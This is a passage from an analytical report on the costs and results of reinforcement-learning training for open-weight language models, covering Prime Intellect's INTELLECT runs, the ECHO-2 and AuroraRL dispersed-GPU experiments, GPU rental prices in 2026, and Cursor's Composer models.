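The largest gain amounts to less than one AIME problem. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small improvement to QwQ having already been trained with RL, and expect larger gains to require a better base model, such as Alibaba's newer Qwen3, or better data and environments. They attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and programming.

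Their explanation fits the evidence that RL mostly draws out what a base model can already do. Alibaba had presumably drawn out much of that ability before Prime Intellect began. Earlier RL also seems to have made QwQ harder to train. It became unstable sooner than a model DeepSeek distilled from R1, although both descended from the same Qwen2.5 model. In all of Jaghouar and colleagues' trial runs, the randomness of the model's word choices fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. Tighter limits on each update delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

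INTELLECT-2 had a second goal, which was to let users set how long the model thinks. Each training prompt named a target length, and the reward included a penalty for missing it:

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer 1,000 tokens too long or too short lost 0.3 points. The model never learned to keep to its target lengths. Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short for it to learn this, and leave open whether a heavier penalty would have worked.

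All of this is weak evidence against dispersal, because nobody ran the same recipe from QwQ on a single site, and such a run might have gained just as little. INTELLECT-2 showed that strangers' hardware can supply most of the computing for a 32-billion-parameter RL run without leaving the learner idle. It did not show whether a small developer can use that arrangement to greatly improve a base model, which is the result that would matter for the capital barrier.

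### INTELLECT-3's training and scores

The company changed nearly everything for INTELLECT-3. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. This time the starting model had not had its final tuning.

The first stage was fine-tuning on worked examples. The main data came to about 217 billion tokens, much of it reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. INTELLECT-3 is therefore partly a distilled model, like Sky-T1 and s1, though on a much larger scale. A shorter second round of fine-tuning trained it to use tools and carry out long tasks.

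RL then ran on 480 GPUs, with 352 generating rollouts and 128 running the learner. The tasks included 21,200 mathematics problems, 8,600 programming problems, 29,300 science questions and 11,600 logic puzzles. The model also had to research questions on the web and fix bugs in real software projects, with up to 200 turns for each fix. Rollouts could be up to 65,536 tokens long, and the system discarded any that spanned more than eight versions of the model.

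| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 83.1 |

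The last two tests cover expert-level questions from many fields and broad general knowledge. The GLM-4.5-Air column is for Z.ai's own finished version of the model, so the difference between the first two columns measures how much better Prime Intellect's tuning was than Z.ai's. It doesn't directly measure how much RL added to the untuned base.

INTELLECT-3 beat its main teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, by almost 15 points on AIME 2025 and by 7 in programming, whereas the small distilled models of early 2025 all scored below their teachers. RL is the most likely reason, since Senghaas and colleagues saw scores rise throughout RL training. The base model may also have contributed, because Z.ai had already reached 82.0 with it.

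Science scores improved least, although science had the largest of these problem sets. INTELLECT-3 scored only 1.1 points above Z.ai's version on GPQA Diamond, and below its teacher. Graduate-level science depends heavily on knowing facts, and a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. A second developer thus met the same limit as the cheap reproductions.

Senghaas and colleagues describe INTELLECT-3 as outperforming larger frontier models, but their comparison includes no closed models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro eight days before INTELLECT-3 and reported scores, all without tools, of 95.0 percent on AIME 2025, 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond and 37.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Google tested under its own conditions, but INTELLECT-3 trailed by 17 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on Humanity's Last Exam, gaps too wide for test conditions to explain. INTELLECT-3 was close to the frontier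 in competition mathematics, where scores were approaching the ceiling. In science it had roughly reached the level of o1-preview, which was then fourteen months old. INTELLECT-3 therefore matched a past frontier, and how far it lagged depended heavily on the subject.

### What INTELLECT-3 cost

Prime Intellect had the 512 H200s for two months, which covered fine-tuning, RL and numerous ablations (trial runs that vary one part of the recipe). Taking two months as 60 days,

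512 GPUs × 24 hours × 60 days = 737,280 GPU-hours

At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, those GPU-hours would cost $1.5 million to $2.2 million. This is an upper bound on GPU spending in those two months, since the cluster was probably not busy all the time. The GPU-hour total is about five times what DeepSeek reported for R1.

According to the reported timing, one RL step used 480 GPUs for about 25 minutes, or 200 GPU-hours, and produced a batch of 4,096 rollouts. At the same prices, a step cost $400 to $600, or 10 to 15 cents per rollout, including the learner's computation. R1-Zero's rollouts had cost just under four cents each. Another hundred steps would have cost $40,000 to $60,000 and taken less than two days.

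Scores were still rising when Senghaas and colleagues stopped, so more RL would probably have helped. But the price of a hundred steps doesn't show how many it would take to close the 17-point gap in science, or whether RL could close it at all.

The GPU estimates for the two months leave out several large costs. Z.ai paid for the base model. Other organizations had generated most of the fine-tuning data with DeepSeek's model and published it. During training, more than 4,000 simulated computers at a time ran the model's programs. Prime Intellect had also spent the previous six months on ablations, according to its release statement, *INTELLECT-3*. If the technical report's 22 authors each cost $200,000 a year, six months of their work came to $2.2 million, as much as the highest estimate for the GPUs.

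A total of perhaps $5 million is tiny for OpenAI or Anthropic but far more than most university groups can afford. Prime Intellect could afford it because it had raised about $20 million by then, including $15 million announced in February 2025. Buying 512 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each would have used about $15 million of that. Renting the GPUs made the run affordable, and renting works just as well for one site as for ten.

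### Why one site

Prime Intellect could in principle have relaxed the site constraint further by placing the 352 GPUs that generated rollouts elsewhere, leaving only the learner's 128 GPUs in one place. Senghaas and colleagues note that their software can spread rollout generation over several clusters. Prime Intellect's account of the engineering suggests why the company did not do this.

The reason the paper discusses most for using a single cluster is the learner's need for a fast network. Senghaas and colleagues connected the machines at 400 gigabits per second, almost 700 times the speed at which INTELLECT-2's weights were sent, and an early version of the update software still congested the network. But INTELLECT-2's learner also ran in one place, so this requirement alone can't explain why the rollouts were moved to the same cluster.

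Fine-tuning explains more of the move to one cluster. It involves no rollouts, so all of its computing is learner work, which Senghaas and colleagues spread over all 512 GPUs. Once the company had a cluster of that size for fine-tuning, moving the rollouts elsewhere during reinforcement learning would have left most of it idle. A developer that skips fine-tuning, or does it quickly on the learner's own GPUs, would not have this reason to keep the rollouts on the same cluster.

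INTELLECT-3 was also so large that only contributors with data-centre hardware could have held a whole copy. At two bytes per parameter, its 106 billion parameters take up 212 gigabytes. Four RTX 3090s have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for INTELLECT-2's weights but less than half of what INTELLECT-3 needs.

The kind of task was a further obstacle. During INTELLECT-2's training run, contributors' machines executed the programs the model wrote. Jaghouar and colleagues considered their safeguards adequate for simple programming puzzles but warned that tasks with access to files would need stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3 worked on whole software projects, in more than 20,000 prepared setups. Prime Intellect ran these on machines it managed, which is much easier than making them safe on a stranger's computer.

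Prime Intellect could probably have managed the delays of training INTELLECT-3 across distant machines. At INTELLECT-2's delivery speed, a full copy of the model would have taken 48 minutes to arrive, about as long as two training steps. Even after adding the time needed to generate rollouts, staleness could have stayed within the limit of eight steps. Cursor's later run for Composer 2 shows that a well-funded company can disperse a large run when it has a reason to.

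Prime Intellect kept INTELLECT-2's asynchronous training but dropped the scattered hardware. The company now calls asynchronous training the only practical way to scale RL to long tasks with tools, and it also has advantages within a single building. Updating the model's weights while rollouts were still in progress more than halved the time per step on the 512-GPU cluster.

The two runs can't show whether training at one site gives better results, because INTELLECT-3 also had a newer base model, a huge fine-tuning stage and more varied environments, any of which could explain its larger gains. The runs do suggest that a small company with a few million dollars can find 512 GPUs in one place, and that when it can, the benefits of dispersal don't justify the added difficulty. That choice would change only if GPUs at a single site were harder to find or scattered GPUs were much cheaper.

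### From training models to renting out the means

Prime Intellect has since built its business around helping other companies run RL. In August 2025 it opened the Environments Hub, a public collection of RL environments. Each is a self-contained software package that a developer can add to a training run without rewriting anything. The Hub had more than 500 environments by November 2025, and INTELLECT-3 used only a small fraction of them.

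Sharing environments lowers a cost that dispersing the training does not. A university group that needs a web-research environment can download one instead of spending months building it. The company pays for contributions through bounties and residencies, however, so the supply isn't entirely free, and the count of 500 environments is little evidence of their quality. A public environment also gives its users no advantage over a leading lab, which can download it as well.

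Prime Intellect then moved to hosted training, introducing a platform called Lab in February 2026 and releasing it more widely in May. A customer supplies an environment and chooses an open-weight model, and the company runs the training on its own infrastructure. Many customers share the company's cluster, so each avoids the site constraint and most of the up-front capital without dispersing the training.

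Axios (2026) reported in July that Prime Intellect had raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion from backers including the chip makers Nvidia and Intel. The company's announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, reports annualized revenue of more than $100 million and over 6,000 customers. The revenue comes from GPU rentals, managed training, serving models and running simulated computers, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* groups the company with the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies in a crowded market.

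Prime Intellect argues in the same announcement that pretraining concentrated frontier AI in a few labs and that RL reverses this. Its own history supports the narrower claim that a company can now buy RL on an open-weight model by the hour. Offering that service still takes capital. Prime Intellect needed more than $150 million in total funding to do so and plans "ever-larger compute clusters". The provider now raises the capital that each developer would once have needed and spreads it over thousands of customers.

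Prime Intellect's own models have advanced more slowly than its business. The company released *INTELLECT-3.1*, which is the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3 with further RL on mathematics, programming, software engineering and tool use. It had not announced an INTELLECT-4 by early June 2026.

*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect used GLM-5.3 in October 2026 to rewrite its coding assistant, Prime Agent, in another programming language. More than 2,000 agents processed over 200 billion tokens in two weeks. The choice of GLM-5.3 suggests that Prime Intellect did not consider its own year-old model line the best tool for demanding software work, even though it had the training system and environments in house. It also shows how much the company still relies on other developers' base models.

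### Ramp's spreadsheet model

The best-documented customer result comes from Ramp, a financial software company. Its spreadsheet assistant used 17.8 percent of its tool calls to look for the right data. Ramp trained a small, fast model called Fast Ask on Prime Intellect's platform to take over the search.

Ramp Labs' *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* sets out the method. Fast Ask started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Ramp generated artificial business workbooks with questions of 14 types, such as finding the invoice that matches a payment. Some workbooks contained irrelevant sheets or incomplete summaries to mislead the model. It could list the sheets, read up to 1,000 cells at a time or run a short program, and had 15 turns to answer. The reward was

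reward = 1.0 × correct + 0.1 × efficient + 0.05 × concise

so a wrong answer could never make up for itself by being quick. The run took 100 steps and about 26 hours. It used at most 205,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

| Model | Exact answers | Time relative to Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Ask | 66.25% | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.88% | 1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.38% | 1.60 |
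| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before RL | 56.25% | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.88% | 1.00 |

This is a narrow match with a leading lab's model, and RL produced the gain over the base model without any distillation by Ramp. In that respect, it is more direct evidence on the question about small developers than INTELLECT-3 is. All five percentages are consistent with a test of 160 attempts. On a test of that size, Fast Ask's lead over Opus would be seven answers, which could easily be luck. The 10-point gain over the base model would be 16 answers, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

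Ramp also chose conditions that suited its product. The test questions came from the same synthetic dataset as the training tasks, so Fast Ask had practice that the Claude models lacked. Ramp switched off reasoning mode for every model because it cared about speed, and Opus might well have done better with it on. Ramp Labs credits much of the improvement to better search planning and to answers in the required format, but better formatting can be mistaken for better reasoning.

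The firms reporting the result have an interest in it. Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* is a customer success story that reports the same scores. One of the two people who wrote Ramp's account works for Prime Intellect, and Ramp's co-chief executive is an investor in Prime Intellect. No outside group has reported repeating the test.

Even after generous allowances for all this, Fast Ask is useful to Ramp because it roughly equals Opus at one job and answers in 27 percent less time. Training it took a day on rented hardware. Ramp still uses frontier models for the harder work of judgment and its own model to fetch the numbers.

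## What renting scattered GPUs saves: the ECHO-2 and AuroraRL experiments

Scattered GPUs would have had to be much cheaper than a single cluster to make dispersal worthwhile for INTELLECT-3. Experiments with two systems from 2026 give a rough idea of the savings. With ECHO-2, Song and colleagues cut the cost of RL by about a third on an 8-billion-parameter model, but by less than 5 percent on a 32-billion-parameter one. With AuroraRL, Ruan and colleagues processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as they estimate for a reserved cluster.

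Both results depend heavily on which providers' prices the calculation uses, and an ordinary change in rental prices can eliminate the saving. Dispersal more reliably reduces how many GPUs a developer needs in one place and how long it has to rent them.

### Four A100s and eight gaming cards

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics in two ways. In the single-site version, eight A100s (Nvidia data-center GPUs) both generated the rollouts and updated the model. In the ECHO-2 version, four A100s updated the model, and RTX 5090s, which Nvidia sells for gaming, generated the rollouts over slow connections. On May 1, 2026, an A100 cost $3.06 an hour at Google Cloud and an RTX 5090 cost $0.35 at vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their GPUs, so eight RTX 5090s cost less than one A100.

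The two versions learned about equally well. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1 percent to 48.8 percent with ECHO-2 and 47.9 percent on the single site, and the averages over five mathematics tests were 35.8 and 35.3. Song and colleagues disabled chain-of-thought prompting, so the starting score probably understates what Qwen3 could already do, but this matters little for the comparison because both versions had the same starting point.

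The number of gaming cards depends mostly on the network. A copy of the model is about 16 gigabytes, and at 100 megabits per second it took 24 minutes to reach the rollout machines. An update took about 27 minutes, and the learner sent out new weights after every second one. The provisioning rule from the first section then gives the speed the rollout machines need, relative to a network with instant delivery:

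k × T ÷ (k × T − B) = 54.4 ÷ (54.4 − 24.0) ≈ 1.8

Eight cards were exactly enough to keep the learner busy. By default, ECHO-2 rents 10 percent more capacity than the rule requires, or nine cards here. If new weights had arrived instantly, four or five would have been enough. The rule is conservative because it ignores the rollouts that machines keep producing with old weights while the new ones arrive. Still, when Song and colleagues varied the number of cards, the learner's idle time dropped almost to zero at about the number the rule predicted.

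The cost of a training step is the hourly rent multiplied by the time the step takes:

single site: 8 × $3.06 × 1,508.2 ÷ 3,600 = $10.26

ECHO-2: (4 × $3.06 + 8 × $0.35) × 1,631.2 ÷ 3,600 = $6.81

The dispersed run takes 8 percent longer per step than the single-site run but costs 34 percent less. With nine cards, the saving is 32 percent. Song and colleagues report savings of 33.3 to 36.3 percent, a range that includes a comparison with a slower, asynchronous version of the single-site run.

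The four A100s account for $12.24 of the $15.04 that ECHO-2 costs per hour, or 81 percent. They run the learner, which has to stay in one place. Even if the gaming cards that generate rollouts were free, a step would still cost $5.55, so no discount on rollouts could have saved more than 46 percent.

In INTELLECT-2, by contrast, rollouts took 4.5 times as much computing as the learner. Rollouts can take most of the computing and still be a small part of the bill when the machines that generate them cost a ninth as much per hour. Longer rollouts would change the proportions, because there would be more work to move to cheap hardware. ECHO-2's rollouts stopped at 8,192 tokens, whereas INTELLECT-3's could run to 65,536.

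### How much of the saving is Google's price

The calculation compares one of the largest clouds with one of the cheapest marketplaces, so it combines the benefits of scattering the rollouts and leaving an expensive provider. Changing the prices while keeping the hardware and timings fixed separates these two effects.

| A100 per hour | RTX 5090 per hour | Single-site step | ECHO-2 step | Saving |
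|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.06 | $0.35 | $10.26 | $6.81 | 34% |
| $1.50 | $0.35 | $5.03 | $3.99 | 21% |
| $1.00 | $0.35 | $3.35 | $3.08 | 8% |
| $3.06 | $0.69 | $10.26 | $8.05 | 22% |
| $3.06 | $1.39 | $10.26 | $10.58 | −3% |
| $1.50 | $0.69 | $5.03 | $5.22 | −4% |

When an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, dispersal saves 21 percent. But a developer could save 51 percent by keeping all eight A100s at one site and switching from Google to a provider that charges $1.50. Each step would then cost $5.03 instead of $10.26, and there would be no slow network to manage. A single-site run costs less than the ECHO-2 run at Google's prices if its A100s rent for less than about $2.03 an hour.

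The hourly totals that Ruan and colleagues give for mixed sets of GPUs imply that such prices did exist, with an A100 renting for about $1 an hour through Prime Intellect in early 2026. At that price dispersal saves 8 percent. Below about 82 cents, dispersal costs more than keeping the work in one place.

The price of the gaming cards matters as much. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* lists the same card at $1.39 an hour in its "secure" cloud and $0.69 in its "community" cloud. At $1.39, the ECHO-2 run costs more than the single-site run, even if the single site rents its A100s from Google.

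Song and colleagues also tested rollout machines at a mixture of prices. When the system picked those that produced the most rollouts per dollar, a step cost $8.10. If the learner was the same four A100s, the nine machines averaged about 63 cents an hour, and the saving over the single site was 21 percent. Picking machines at random instead raised the cost of a step by 15 percent, so a developer that takes whatever is available can expect to save less than the headline figure.

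Their cost figures count only GPU time. Large clouds also charge for data that leaves their network. The learner limits the load on its own connection by sending the weights to a few machines, which pass them on to the others. With the slowest connection in the delivery tests, it would send three copies, or 48 gigabytes in total. At an assumed 8 cents a gigabyte, with one delivery for every two steps, the charge would be $1.92 a step, more than half of the $3.44 that dispersal saves. Placing the learner with a provider that doesn't charge for outgoing data would avoid this, as would sending only the changed weights.

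### A 32-billion-parameter model saves 4.6 percent

In their largest test, Song and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, the model INTELLECT-2 started from, with both ECHO-2 and Prime Intellect's training software. Both setups used eight H100s (the generation after the A100) as the learner. Prime Intellect's software ran rollouts on ten more H100s at the same site, while ECHO-2 ran them on 76 RTX 5090s spread over a wide area. A hundred steps cost $1,914 with Prime Intellect's software and $1,826 with ECHO-2, and rewards rose at the same pace in both.

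Both totals correspond to the same 36.7 hours of rent, so the whole difference is in the hourly price of the rollout machines:

10 × $2.90 = $29.00

76 × $0.35 = $26.60

The saving disappears if a gaming card costs more than 38 cents an hour, or if an H100 costs less than $2.66 an hour. With RTX 5090s at Runpod's community price of 69 cents an hour, the dispersed run would cost 45 percent more than the single-site run.

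Song and colleagues warn against comparing the 4.6 percent directly with the 33 to 36 percent from the smaller model, because the smaller run's baseline used the same eight expensive GPUs for everything, while the larger run's already had separate machines for rollouts. They consider the 4.6 percent a conservative measure of what their delivery and scheduling methods add, since they gave Prime Intellect's software an ideal local network. But the 32-billion-parameter test is more realistic for a small developer, because someone who can rent 18 GPUs at one site will already divide the work sensibly and wants to know whether it is worth replacing ten of them with scattered gaming cards.

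Memory helps explain why so many cards were needed. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-8B uses half of that and leaves the rest for rollouts in progress. QwQ-32B uses 62 gigabytes, which would nearly fill two cards, so in practice each copy needs at least three. Those cards must exchange intermediate results for every token they generate. A single H100, with 80 gigabytes, can hold the whole model.

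The problem gets worse as models grow. INTELLECT-3's 212 gigabytes of weights would need seven RTX 5090s, with little room left for rollouts. A developer can save memory by storing the weights at lower precision, but then the model that generates the rollouts differs slightly from the one the learner is updating. The cheapest scattered hardware is therefore best suited to small models, but the strongest open-weight base models are large. For those, a developer would have to use scattered data-center GPUs, as AuroraRL does.

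### Why only about 1 percent of the weights change

AuroraRL sends only the 1 to 3 percent of stored weights that change in an RL step. The rest stay the same because their updates are too small to register at the precision used to store the weights.

RL uses very small updates. Typical learning rates are around 0.000001, about a hundredth of those in pretraining, because the aim is to adjust the model's behavior without disturbing what it already knows. The learner can keep its own weights at high precision, but the rollout machines use a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent only certain values. Near 0.02, for example, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.000122 apart. Suppose a step moves a weight near 0.02 by 0.000001. The stored version changes only if the move happens to cross the midpoint between two neighboring values, and the chance of that is

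0.000001 ÷ 0.000122 ≈ 0.8 percent

At a pretraining rate of 0.0001, the same calculation gives 82 percent. The small movements add up in the learner's high-precision copy until the rounded value changes, and the rollout machines then receive the change.

Ruan and colleagues found that an update changed 0.96 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, 1.85 percent in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.56 percent in Llama3-8B. Two other RL algorithms gave nearly the same result as GRPO, and the share stayed below 1 percent for most of an 800-step run. The changes are scattered over every layer, so the learner also has to send their positions. AuroraRL records each position as the distance from the previous change, which usually takes one or two bytes instead of four or more. An update for Qwen3-8B shrinks from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes, and the rollout machines can still reconstruct the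 exact weights.

In the main tests, the learner was in the United States and the rollout machines were in Canada, connected at 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. Five steps took 15 minutes 48 seconds when the learner sent the full model, and 5 minutes 9 seconds when it sent only the changes. Ruan and colleagues then ran a smaller model with four rollout GPUs in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Compared with keeping all four in Canada, this reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 13.7 percent when the learner sent only the changes, and by 83 percent when it sent the full model.

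ECHO-2 sent full copies of the model, and Song and colleagues list sending only the changes as future work. A 202-megabyte update would reach their machines in about 16 seconds instead of 24 minutes. By their rule, they would then need five gaming cards instead of eight, but dropping three would save only about 48 cents a step. The larger benefits of sparse updates would be lower data charges and fresher rollouts.

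### How fresh the rollouts have to be

The two groups' results differ on how much fresher rollouts help. Song and colleagues' training broke down only at a staleness limit of eleven updates. They cite an analysis by some of the same researchers in which the highest safe learning rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to staleness. On that basis, going from three updates to eleven would require a learning rate about a quarter as high. The model would then learn more slowly, and the extra training steps could cost more than using a slow network saved.

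Ruan and colleagues found that accuracy fell at much shorter delays. They trained Qwen3-4B for 800 steps and tested it on AIME 2024 with 16 attempts per problem. Accuracy was about 73 percent with a delay of one step, 67 percent with two, and 63 percent with four. The evidence is thin, since ten points on AIME is three problems and the scores on MATH-500 differed by less than two points. They also designed AuroraRL to keep the delay at one step, so the result favors their system. But if they are right, a dispersed run that sends full copies saves money partly by producing a worse model.

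### AuroraRL's prices and minimum terms

Ruan and colleagues collected these prices for 16 GPUs, mostly in January 2026.

| Arrangement | Price per hour | Minimum term |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s at AWS, fast network | $32 | 24 hours |
| 16 H100s at Lambda, fast network | $38 | 1 week |
| 8 H100s at Hyperbolic, 8 at Hyperstack | $27 | 1 hour |
| 8 H100s at Hyperbolic, 8 A100s at Lambda | $26 | 1 hour |
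| 16 H100s at Google, withdrawable at short notice | About $64 | 1 hour |

The $26 mixed set is a worse deal than the $27 set. An A100 did about half the work of an H100 in these tests, so the mixed set is equivalent to 12 H100s at $2.17 each, compared with $1.69 each in the $27 set. Google's "spot" instances, which it sells at a discount but can withdraw, cost more than twice as much as ordinary rentals from the smaller companies.

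Lambda's one-week minimum made the 48-hour run in the first section so expensive. AWS's minimum is only one day, but using 16 GPUs for four hours would still cost $768 there, compared with $108 across two clouds. The smaller commitment is most useful for trial runs, which are short and often fail. On runs long enough that the minimums don't matter, the two-cloud set costs 16 percent less than AWS and 29 percent less than Lambda.

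The figures for tokens per dollar come from a separate comparison. For Qwen3-8B, four H100s and eight A100s cost $15.88 an hour and processed about 15,900 tokens per second, or 3.6 million tokens per dollar. A reserved cluster of eight H100s would cost $19.92 an hour and process about 16,500 tokens per second, or 3.0 million per dollar. The first setup therefore processes 1.21 times as many tokens per dollar, so each token costs 17 percent less. For Qwen3-14B the ratio is 1.59, so each token costs 37 percent less.

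Ruan and colleagues estimated how long the single-site version would take instead of running it. They took the timings of the dispersed run and replaced the long-distance transfer times with those of a fast local network. The estimate is reasonable because everything else in the run stays the same, but a team working at one site might have arranged the hardware differently.

Much of the 1.59 ratio also comes from rounding up. The dispersed run for Qwen3-14B used the equivalent of 12 H100s, but the reserved clusters come in blocks of eight, so the comparison includes the cost of 16 H100s at the single site but the output of only 12. If a provider rented out exactly 12, the ratio would fall to about 1.19, close to the figure for the smaller model. The larger saving is real for a developer whose needs fall awkwardly between two block sizes, but not for one who needs exactly eight or 16 GPUs.

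The remaining saving comes mostly from not paying for a fast network. The reserved H100s cost $2.49 an hour each, while the scattered GPUs cost about $1.99 for the same amount of work, and the longer distances reduce speed by 4 or 5 percent. But a developer can also avoid paying for the fast network while keeping the GPUs in one building. Hyperbolic charged $39 an hour for 16 H100s with a fast network and $31 without one, and sparse updates make the ordinary network good enough for rollouts. The learners in these tests had at most six GPUs, few enough for a single server. A learner that spans many servers still needs the fast network, so the saving would apply only to the rollout machines.

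Neither group tested a model close in size to the best open-weight ones. Ruan and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters and Song and colleagues at 32 billion, both because they lacked computing power. Developers have trained larger models across regions, as Cursor did with Composer 2, but Ruan and colleagues attribute Cursor's choice to a shortage of capacity in any one region and do not mention price.

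### Interruptions and engineering time

Cheap machines become unavailable more often. Ruan and colleagues note that a spot instance typically lasts only a few hours before the cloud provider takes it back, so a run of several days will lose machines many times. These losses do little harm to RL training because each one destroys only the rollouts in progress on that machine. In a test with four rollout GPUs, Google withdrew one at the sixth step. Throughput dropped from 13,400 to 4,700 tokens per second, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 on the remaining three. A replacement joined at the fourteenth step and restored the original throughput.

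When Song and colleagues removed one of eight gaming cards, throughput fell by 12.5 percent, or by 16.5 percent if the lost machine had been passing weights to others. Recovery took about four or five minutes, and the learner's idle time rose by less than three percentage points. They say that with their usual spare capacity, they would not have needed to replace the lost machine. They make no claims about losing half the machines at once, which could happen if better-paying customers suddenly fill a marketplace.

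Machines of different speeds also need careful scheduling. When Ruan and colleagues gave A100s and slower L40s equal shares of the work, the A100s were idle much of the time. Dividing the work in proportion to speed raised throughput by 26 to 36 percent. A developer that divides the work equally could lose more than it saves on the hardware.

Engineering time is probably the largest hidden cost for a small team. AuroraRL adds about 5,000 lines of code to Prime Intellect's training software, and someone has to maintain such code, deal with several providers and find out why a machine in another country has stopped responding. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year costs about $3,850 a week. ECHO-2 saves $3.44 a step, so covering one week of that engineer's time would take about 1,100 steps, or three weeks of continuous training. The total saving on the 32-billion-parameter run was $88, which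 is less than the engineer costs for an hour.

These costs become a smaller share of the total as runs get larger, because the same software can manage 80 machines or 800. A saving of 17 percent on a $1 million run is $170,000, enough to employ an engineer for most of a year. A team can also buy managed rollouts from a company that handles the scattered machines, though the company will keep part of the saving as its fee.

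### Rents in 2026

The prices in both experiments date from the first five months of 2026, and rents changed a lot during the year. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rentals. The firm reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

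A one-hour minimum term doesn't help developers when no provider has GPUs to rent by the hour. Providers could now insist on longer contracts and larger prepayments. At $2.35 an hour per GPU, a one-year contract for just 16 H100s commits the developer to about $329,000, roughly what DeepSeek reported for the whole RL stage of R1. In such a market, dispersal may be more useful for finding GPUs than for saving money, since eight free GPUs at each of eight providers are easier to find than 64 at one.

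Prices kept rising through the summer. 潘 reports in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates by about 30 percent on June 1 and AWS raised the price of its prepaid blocks by about 20 percent on July 1. The article describes small customers who rent on demand as the most exposed, because providers may give large customers priority. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October, Runpod's listed price for an H100 rose from $3.29 to $3.99 and the AWS block price rose from $5.19 to $5.97.

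Listed prices overstate what many customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transactions with smaller cloud companies was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). With gaming cards still at 35 cents an hour, ECHO-2 saves 14 percent on a 32-billion-parameter model at the advertised H100 rate and under 2 percent at the transaction rate. At the one-year contract price from March, the dispersed run costs 7 percent more than the single-site run.

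If all GPU rents rise by the same proportion, the percentage that dispersal saves doesn't change, but every RL run becomes more expensive. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that rents and AI token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026. Since rents were up for most of the year, running one's own RL became more expensive while buying a stronger model's outputs became cheaper. This favors distillation for a small developer choosing between the two.

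The market became suddenly oversupplied in November, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Brokers said that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Their servers could suit a small developer well, because the startups have already made the long commitment and may accept a short sublease to recover some of their money.

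Not all GPUs became cheaper, however. Elon Musk said in December that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks and falling for smaller clusters that don't need fast networks, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). This is one executive's account, not backed by a price index. If he is right, the premium for a large, fast cluster is growing, and so is the saving from running rollouts on ordinary connections. A developer could also get much of that saving by renting a small learner and putting cheap rollout machines next to it.

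## Cursor's Composer models: a smaller firm at the coding frontier

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, spread out its rollouts because it had trouble finding enough GPUs in one place. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model it trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 using rollouts from clusters in the United States and Europe. On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and within three points of GPT-5.4. Composer 2 is the best evidence so far that a company outside the leading labs can reach the frontier with an open-weight model and dispersed RL.

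By August, SpaceX owned Cursor, and the two companies had trained a larger model from scratch. Cursor's chief executive said the training used more than 100,000 GPUs. Composer 2 shows that a company outside the leading labs can roughly match them in one domain. Cursor's later choices suggest that it did not expect to keep up, or to compete outside coding, without a giant cluster.

### A small firm with tens of thousands of GPUs

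In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, put Cursor's computing at tens of thousands of GPUs, compared with millions at the big labs. If Cursor rented 20,000 GPUs at $2.35 an hour each, the one-year rate for an H100 in March 2026, it would pay about $1.1 million a day, or $412 million a year. Cursor used B300s, which are newer and more expensive, for at least part of the training.

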